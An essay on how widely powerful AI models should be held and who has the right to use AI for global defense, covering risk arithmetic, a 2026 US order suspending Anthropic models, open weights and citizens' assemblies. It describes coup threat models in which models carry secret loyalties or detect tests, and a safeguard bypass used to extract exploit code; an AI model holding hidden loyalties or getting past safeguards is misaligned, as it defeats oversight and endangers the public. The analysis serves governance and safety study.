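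An AI model that could guide any user through making a pandemic virus would come close to being a black ball, which is a strong reason not to publish it. But preventing attacks and using AI for defense are separate tasks, so one authority could stop people from making such viruses while hundreds of laboratories used AI to design vaccines.

Ordinary security is also easier with few holders. Thieves have fewer copies to steal, inspectors can visit three companies more often than three hundred, and a developer that finds a dangerous fault can correct it in one place.

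### The case for many

If only one organization has the strongest AI, nobody else is well placed to stop it from abusing that position. That organization also can't protect everyone. In the earlier example of differential access, a program that covered 30 percent of software left at least 70 percent of flaws open, however fast its members worked. Local defenders also know things a distant company doesn't, such as which hospital machine must never restart during an operation.

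Buterin also makes a political argument in his November essay, recalling how people outside Europe learned in the 19th century what it meant to face industrialized opponents without being industrialized themselves. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. They now argue mostly about which companies, countries or elites should control powerful AI, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

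### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance per year of letting a thief take it or of abusing it, and that these chances are independent. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − 0.99^*n*

That is 1 percent for one holder, about 39 percent for 50 and about 87 percent for 200. On these figures alone, spreading the model looks reckless.

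But a failure may do less harm when other people have the same AI and can resist. Suppose that their resistance divides the harm of each failure by *r*. With *n* holders there are *n* times as many failures on average, each doing 1/*r* of the harm, so spreading the model lowers the expected harm only if

*r* > *n*

With 200 holders, each failure would have to do less than half a percent of the harm that a sole holder's failure would do. Whether this is realistic depends on the kind of harm:

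| How the harm of one failure changes | Possible example | Expected harm with 50 holders, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | Designing a pandemic virus | 50 times as high |
| It falls in proportion to the holder's share of the AI | Breaking into computers | The same |
| It falls with the square of that share | Seizing power | One-fiftieth |

The last row assumes that a group with 2 percent of the available AI would hardly ever defeat those holding the other 98 percent, while a group with all of it might succeed. In the first row, AI held by others helps little, because a virus spreads no matter who else has a good model. It therefore makes sense to tightly control virus design and spread other capabilities more widely.

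The value of *r* matters most, but the comparison also assumes that all holders carry the same risk, which they probably don't. A small water company may be easier to steal from than Anthropic, though a sole holder would attract more thieves and have more to gain from abuse. If each small holder were three times as likely to fail as a sole holder, *r* would have to exceed 3*n*.

Whether the holders' failures are independent affects the chance of at least one failure but not the average number of failures. If every holder used the same faulty software, one attack might rob all 50 at once. The holders would then be much less able to resist when they needed to.

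Theft of weights is a special case because the first thief can publish them, and later thefts then do little extra harm. In that case, going from one holder to 200 multiplies the expected harm by about 87 instead of 200. The example also leaves out the main reason to add holders, which is that they would find and fix flaws.

### Using AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the danger in the table's last row. Like Buterin and Amodei, they worry that AI could let someone seize a country without needing help from soldiers and officials, who might refuse.

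They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally. An executive or an intruder at an AI company might train a model to serve them secretly, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

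Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models to help with coups, even when the developers' own executives or governments ask. Independent teams would search the models for secret loyalties. Developers would also tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and would share strong capabilities with several independent institutions. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person controlled enough of it to stage a coup. The three researchers would avoid a single national AI project unless it were needed to reduce other risks.

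Protection against a coup depends on whether the holders of coup-enabling AI can check one another, so developers don't need to give it to everybody. Ten agencies that all obey the same president count as one holder for this purpose, so a legislature with its own AI experts would add more protection than an eleventh agency.

The safeguards have two weaknesses. Secret loyalties are hard to find in a model, especially one that can distinguish tests from real use. And the leaders of companies and governments, who are best placed to impose these rules, are also the people the rules are meant to restrain.

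### An order to switch off two models

In June 2026 the American government showed how much control it already had over access to AI models. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

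Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and it said the directive did not meet that standard.

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government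 lifted the order on June 30.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, and the government did not publish the order, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had stronger evidence. If the bypass had been serious, being able to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours would have been very valuable, and nobody can do that once people have downloaded the model.

The same order took the model away from defenders. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back after about two weeks. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies Dragos and Cisco had kept the older preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost its access. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German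 Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

ENISA waited much longer than the Americans. It had agreed on access to Mythos 5 with Anthropic in early June but did not get it until about September 10, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Moonshot published a model with comparable hacking ability on November 4, so ENISA's head start lasted about eight weeks instead of the five months it could have lasted. The order ended in June, so it can't explain the whole delay, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over which foreign partners to admit.

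### Can a company refuse its government?

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over who could decide how the military used its models. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

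Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation against a critic. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic afterward, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own restrictions.

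Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

The dispute is a practical test of one safeguard against coups, a developer's rule about what its AI may do for a government. Anthropic was able to refuse, but it was blacklisted and spent months in court, and a company with less money or a less favorable judge might have given in. The Pentagon can also look for a supplier with fewer restrictions. Buying from several companies keeps any one of them from dictating terms to the military, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective. A law binding every supplier would be a stronger check than one company's contract.

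The Pentagon's side also has a reasonable argument. If Anthropic were the only supplier, its executives alone could decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. That would be another concentration of power, even if these executives used it well.

### What allies asked for

Many of those who asked for access were friendly governments and banks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out how to get Mythos. GARP quotes him as saying that banks are so closely connected that a "single sort of national approach" to cyber risk can't work. A flaw in one country's payment system can disrupt banks in many others.

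The European Union can regulate how companies use AI in Europe, but The Next Web points out that the EU's AI Act can't make an American company share a model with European regulators. While European agencies waited for access to Anthropic's Mythos, they could not use it to check their own systems. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

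*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been under pressure to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, the US government was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of hacking, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The allies have some bargaining power because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move its national security data gradually to European systems while businesses continue to use American ones. In June, France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French one.

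Strict central control may fail to limit AI to a few holders. Each time the United States cuts off an ally, that ally has more reason to build its own AI or download someone else's. If it does, the number of holders grows, and the new ones have no obligation to follow American safeguards. Giving allies reliable access could keep the number of holders smaller than a ban would.

### Models anyone can download

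Open-weight models offer the most protection against being cut off. A hospital or ministry can run one on its own computers without sending private code abroad, and train it further on its own unusual software. Buterin argues that published weights also reduce the advantage of closed developers and give more people defensive tools.

Kimi K2.7's results give this argument some support, because the model matched the work that caused the June shutdown and its developer, Moonshot, publishes model weights. The German Marshall Fund also cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. But Anthropic described the flaws found in the demonstration it reviewed as minor, relatively simple and already known, so finding them is weak evidence that a free model can protect a complicated network.

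The strongest argument against open weights is about timing. When a company publishes a model's weights, attackers and defenders get them on the same day, so defenders have no head start to install patches. The developer also can't watch for misuse or take the model back.

The harm from releasing a model's weights depends on what defenders have already fixed. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix many flaws in Firefox before the weights of a comparable model became public, so people using the later, free model had fewer left to find. The owner of an abandoned program had no such protection. Restricting access for a period before publication is therefore safer than publishing immediately, as long as defenders use that time to fix flaws.

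Restricting a closed model mainly hurts defenders once criminals can download a free model with the same ability. The June order made sense only for abilities that Fable 5 had and downloadable models lacked. Anthropic's tests found no such abilities in the Amazon report.

Nobody has yet measured whether publishing a strong model's weights leads to more security fixes or more break-ins. This is hard to measure because organizations and criminals can both use the model without telling anyone. The evidence justifies delaying the release of models with new hacking abilities, but not banning open weights in general.

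### Between one holder and everyone

Tiered access, which Anthropic and OpenAI use for cyber defenders, keeps the weights with the developer, which makes *r* much larger. Suppose the developer closes a hijacked account within a day, while stolen weights would stay useful for about 150 days, until a free equivalent appeared. If harm grows steadily with time, *r* is about 150. That is enough for 50 holders, but for 200 the developer would need to further limit what each account can do.

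A developer can also share the results without sharing the model. Anthropic gives trusted security teams, on request, the tools it made to help its partners find flaws. A finished patch can be shared even more widely, because everyone can install it and attackers can't use it against anyone who has.

Tiered access deals well with careless or dishonest users, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest developer or a government that orders the developer to shut everyone out. Several developers in different countries would help, but allied countries had no equivalent of Mythos to fall back on in June 2026.

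A publicly owned holder would not have to please investors. But if one government owned it, it could become the single national project that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Ownership by several governments is safer in this respect and has a precedent. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium together since the 1970s through a company called Urenco, which lets each see what the others are doing.

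Urenco also shows that joint ownership does not prevent theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still needed years to build working centrifuges, whereas a thief could run stolen AI model weights as soon as they had enough chips.

At a G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposed a looser arrangement, an American-led coalition with binding safety rules and organized access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund. This could give allies more predictable access, but an American-led body might not protect them from another American order.

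Buterin's "transparent sandbox" would make it harder for one country to control a model. According to EconoTimes, the sandbox would physically split the model's weights across jurisdictions so that no organization could easily get the complete set. In his essay, Buterin also considers what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights, and the sandbox fits that case.

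One way to build it would be to put a third of a language model's layers in each of three countries. Each layer processes the output of the one before, so every word or piece of a word in an answer would have to pass through all three countries.

A model split among three countries is harder to steal than one copied 50 times, because a thief needs only one copy but all three parts. If each part has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen per year, the chance that all three are stolen in the same year is one in a million. But any of the countries can stop the model by switching off its part. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so per year, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent.

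A variation would store each third in two of the three countries, so that any two could run the model without the other. The chance that too few countries remain to run it falls to about 0.7 percent. Two thefts would be enough to get the whole model, but the chance of that is only about 0.03 percent. If the United States had held one share of Mythos 5 this way, the other two countries could have kept it running in June, provided they were willing to defy Washington.

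The sandbox would be slow. If each trip between countries takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 10,000 words or pieces of words spends 25 minutes in transit. That is fast enough for searching code overnight but too slow to stop an intruder already inside a network. The three countries would also have to agree on whose requests to run, and any of them might train a copy on the model's answers. The company that trained the model would have had all of its weights, so the other partners would have to trust it to delete them.

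## Who has the right to stabilize the world with AI?

If three countries shared a powerful defensive model, they would still hold power over some 190 countries that had no part in it. The ability to protect or restrain other people is different from the right to do so, which philosophers call legitimacy. How strong that right must be depends on what the defender wants to do, and defense-first strategies range from fixing a web browser to deciding which governments may have advanced AI.

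### How much a defense imposes on others

| Action | Example | What others may lose without having agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing one's own software | Mozilla repairs Firefox | Almost nothing |
| Fixing shared software | Volunteers patch a library that thousands of programs use | A program may stop working until its owner adapts it |
| Watching others' computers | A government scans private servers for an escaped AI | Privacy, often without knowing it |
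| Disabling a rival's AI | A state sabotages another state's training run | The AI, its benefits, and perhaps lives if the conflict escalates |
| Enforcing a world order | A coalition decides who may have powerful AI | A say in their own future, possibly forever |

In 2021, after hackers left back doors on many American servers running Microsoft's email software, the FBI got a court's permission to delete the back doors from hundreds of these servers without asking the owners first. It did nothing else to the machines, and it tried to tell the owners afterwards. Few people would call this tyranny, because a judge had approved a narrow task. But to clean every infected server on Earth in one night, an AI agent would have to enter computers in nearly 200 countries, and no court has authority in all of them.

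### Three grounds for a right to act

One old answer is that the right to rule comes from consent. John Locke argued in 1689 that people are naturally free, so nobody can rule them without their agreement. Governments have often claimed that people agree by staying in the country. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. His objection is even stronger against a worldwide security system, because nobody can leave the world. Few governments have everyone's actual consent, so modern theories often settle for a fair procedure in which even the people who are outvoted had a vote.

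Good results are another possible ground for legitimacy. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, when they follow it than when they decide for themselves. A ship's pilot, for example, has this kind of authority over navigation but not over the passengers' private lives. This test is hard to apply to AI because the decision has to be made before the results are known, based on a forecast that usually comes from whoever wants to act.

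The third ground is accountability. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind and the slave could not stop him. On this view, people must be able to challenge those in power and reverse their decisions. A defender with a decisive lead in AI could fail this test even if it treated people well for a century, if they had no way to overrule it.

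It seems reasonable to require more of these grounds the more an action imposes on other people. Good results are enough to justify a bug fix, but enforcing a world order would need all three grounds, because a mistake could affect everyone and might be permanent.

### Applying them to the strategies

Most of what d/acc recommends hardly needs permission. Buying an air filter, for example, takes nothing from anyone. Buterin's emergency switch for AI chips, however, would stop machines that other people own and may depend on. It has some claim to legitimacy because the pause would be temporary and would apply equally to everyone. But equal treatment doesn't amount to consent, so the switch would still need a treaty that most countries had joined.

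The case that countries consent to the entente strategy is weaker for those outside the coalition than for those inside it. Access to AI in return for political support is an offer, because a country that refuses is roughly where it was before, but overwhelming military superiority is closer to a threat. Locke thought that a promise to a robber is not binding, and a country's agreement to join resembles such a promise more as the coalition's military advantage grows.

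Amodei could answer that a dictator has no right to refuse on behalf of people who never chose him. That is a good argument against the dictator, but it does not give the coalition a right to decide for those people, who did not choose the coalition either. Raz's test gives mixed results. A small country might well do better by adopting the coalition's safety tests than by inventing its own, but it is much less obvious that the country would do better by letting the coalition reshape its politics.

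In January Amodei wrote that "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone" were necessary even for the "good" actors (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). His proposed safeguards mostly protect the coalition's citizens. The "eternal 1991" he hopes for is also hard to reconcile with a right to reverse the outcome.

A company that uses an AI model to help Apple find flaws in the iPhone has Apple's consent, and the results benefit nearly everyone. Whether the company had the right to train the model is a harder question. A chemical company that gives its neighbors gas masks still has to explain why it should be allowed to store the gas. AI companies usually reply that others would build such models anyway. That may be true, but each of the others can give the same reason.

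Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, doubts that the industry can be trusted to restrain itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter from the same day, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators, because banks listen to regulators when the government can punish them, while an evaluator such as METR can only report what it finds. Until the laws Amodei has asked for exist, the people these companies put at risk have little power to stop them.

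### The emergency argument

The usual case for acting without permission is that there is no time to ask. Dangerous AI may be months away, a treaty would take years, and only a few actors could prevent a disaster. They should therefore act now and explain themselves later. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. (He uses the comparison to argue for quicker laws, not for ignoring them.)

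This argument is sometimes right. For example, a man is justified in breaking down his neighbor's door to put out a fire. But anyone can see a fire, the neighbor would almost certainly agree, and the emergency ends when the fire is out. An AI emergency may have none of these features.

It matters who declares the emergency. In the Roman Republic, a consul appointed a dictator to deal with a crisis, for a term of normally six months at most. The person who used the extraordinary power was usually not the one who had decided that Rome needed it. An AI company that announces that its rivals are dangerous, and that it must therefore get to superintelligence first, declares the emergency and also claims the power to deal with it.

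The evidence that a foreign project is dangerous is also likely to be poor. Suppose that 2 percent of foreign AI projects are close to something catastrophic, and that an intelligence agency correctly flags 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 27 percent of its alarms would be correct, so a government that sabotaged every flagged project would be attacking a harmless one nearly three times out of four.

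Past overestimates of threats give some reason for the same caution. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and shared the idea with colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after warning of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

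An emergency power also needs an end, and a fixed expiry date is better than a condition such as "until AI is safe." That condition could take decades to meet, and the people who hold the power would probably decide when it had been met. With a fixed date, those who want to continue have to make the case again.

Under articles that a UN commission of lawyers completed in 2001, a state may plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Its action must not seriously harm the essential interests of other states. It also can't plead necessity if it helped to cause the danger, which might rule out a country that had spent years racing to build powerful AI.

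Governments could at least agree in advance on who declares an emergency. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty under which countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. The full proposal is in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). But many of these institutes belong to governments, and a government might pressure its own institute to find an emergency abroad but not at home. Requiring institutes in several countries to agree would make this harder.

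### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each actor decide alone is dangerous even if everyone means well. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, the member with the most optimistic view of it decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose that five actors are each able to disable a rival's AI, that doing so would be harmful, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

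1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

With twenty such actors, the probability is about 64 percent. But if the five actors all relied on the same intelligence report and always made the same mistakes, it would be only 5 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues also model each actor's estimate of an act's value as wrong by a random amount. If the act's harm is about as large as a typical error, one actor would wrongly approve of it about 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does it is about 50 percent.

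An actor who knows about the curse can compensate by requiring a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model with four actors, each should go ahead only if the benefit it estimates is at least as large as a typical error. If the actors can communicate, a vote works better. If the five actors in the first example held a majority vote and obeyed it, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 23 percent to about 0.1 percent.

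The model assumes that everyone is trying to judge the same common good. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the conclusion no longer follows if people have different values. This is a serious limitation here because the American and Chinese governments want different things, in addition to making different errors about what would be good for the world. They therefore need a bargain as well as better estimates.

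### When waiting is the disaster

Requiring everyone's agreement has the opposite fault, because one mistaken veto can block a good action. Suppose an action would save many lives, and five countries each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly vetoing it. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 23 percent. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council, where five members have a veto, as an example of this problem. Real vetoes are often more likely than this, since countries also use them to protect their interests and allies.

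Waiting can have terrible consequences. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council cut the number of peacekeepers there, and hundreds of thousands of people died. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, without the Council's permission. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate", partly because diplomacy had failed. The UN took over Kosovo's civil administration when the bombing ended. Kosovo shows that acting without permission can be defensible. But journalists and refugees had publicly described the abuses there, whereas the evidence of an AI emergency might consist of a few secret test results.

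*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone have often made the world better. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. It adds that pressure to conform is already strong. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War.

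These examples show why people should be free to dissent, but they give little support to a coalition that takes control of the world's AI. Tubman freed people from other people's control, and Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to judge its government. The essay itself accepts that weapons technology warrants particular caution. One of its readers suggests the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which seems about right for sabotage and world orders but too strict for fixing a browser.

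### The view from outside the coalition

A vote raises the question of who may take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that including only actors able to carry out a project would favor its supporters, since some actors who thought it was a bad idea never developed the ability. In AI, such a vote would include the United States, China and a few companies, but not the countries that had decided against racing. However, there is a case for excluding a country that intends to ignore any result it dislikes.

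Most countries have had little part in making rules for AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

China has presented itself as the champion of those countries. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international institution dedicated to AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. These positions suit China, which is the main target of American chip controls, and equality between governments doesn't protect people from surveillance by their own government. But the complaint about exclusive groups may still be right, since a country that the entente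 leaves out has the same grievance whether or not China shares it.

The Völkerrechtsblog post takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for the new institution. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for many of those inspections, recognizes five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons. India refused to join partly because it considered this discriminatory. Excluded countries would have the same objection to an AI treaty that froze the lead of the countries already ahead.

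Countries without frontier AI may also disagree about what AI is for. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution, and says that concern for development and control over data is more common in Africa and India. The government of a country with too few doctors may reasonably worry more about losing access to medical AI than about a distant superintelligence.

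These countries do have some leverage. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that "middle powers" could set conditions for access to their markets. A large group of them might get safety commitments from companies that want their customers. The UN also gives them a voice, although the American government rejected centralized international control of AI in September 2025. António Guterres, who insists that AI must always remain under human control, will soon step down as UN secretary-general. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, therefore consider the choice of his successor critical.

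### A citizens' assembly for the world

Landemore wants to ask ordinary people directly. Her plan has three stages, so that something useful exists even if time runs out:

1. AI chatbots, which already reach more than a billion people, ask users what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
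3. Local and national citizens' assemblies consider the main questions, if possible alongside referendums. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

Parts of this have worked on a small scale. In 2022 Meta organized online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which made it less biased in some respects. But a small team at Anthropic, with help from the model and a few outside experts, again wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026.

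Landemore admits that a document from the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users do not represent humanity. AI models might also distort the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She replies that early democratic constitutions left out women and that later generations corrected this. But many women lived their whole lives under those constitutions without a vote, and if AI gave somebody permanent control, later generations might be unable to correct such exclusions.

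The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it. That is probably too weak to stop a government that believes it is about to win the race.

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, gave the assembly a more specific job in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They think the AI race resembles a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. All the hunters would prefer the stag, and they go after hares only because they don't trust each other.

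Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 1 to each developer, racing is worth 0.5, and slowing down while someone else races is worth 0. A developer should slow down if it is more than 50 percent sure that all the others will. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it must be about 84 percent sure that each one will slow down. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can reassure a rival government, so they propose an assembly independent of both companies and states.

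This is a hopeful view of the race, because if Washington or Beijing values winning more than a joint slowdown, as the entente strategy seems to assume, trust will not make it slow down. The assembly might also have trouble winning that trust. If it had 1,000 members allocated by population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. American politicians would object to those numbers, and others would ask how freely the Chinese members could speak.

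An assembly is also too slow for an emergency. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which doesn't usually require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could therefore decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, independent experts could judge whether AI had passed that limit, and a treaty could specify what happens next and for how long. That way, no single body would both declare the emergency and benefit from it.

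The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for focusing on randomly chosen assemblies, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A temporary assembly cannot vote out officials who ignore it. France's citizens' convention on climate made 149 proposals, and the government weakened or dropped many. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because a binding referendum followed.

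Supporters of assemblies have suggested smaller steps. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, including the UN's Global Dialogue. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board with a citizens' assembly. That would give outsiders power over at least one company without waiting for every government to agree.

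### What international law could add

Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, argues with Walton in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that lawyers too should respond to the industry's warnings, with urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the international chemical weapons watchdog, point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

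The publication Just Security notes that the existing international ban on the use of force covers every kind of weapon. A missile attack on a foreign data center would therefore be illegal unless it was self-defense or the UN Security Council had authorized it. The law on covert sabotage is less settled, because governments disagree about when a cyberattack that causes no physical damage counts as force.

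Lawyers can help settle such questions without waiting for a treaty. During the Covid pandemic, Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 specialists signed each one, and the group plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Koh said the experts took this route because official efforts were deadlocked. The statements do not bind governments, but they make it harder for governments to claim that the rules are unclear.

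International law's main weakness is enforcement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbors. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) examines whether international law should govern AI. Countries usually have little need for international law when fixing software. But a treaty on disabling a rival's AI or enforcing a world order can at least set the conditions in advance, while no country yet knows whether it will be the one acting or the target.
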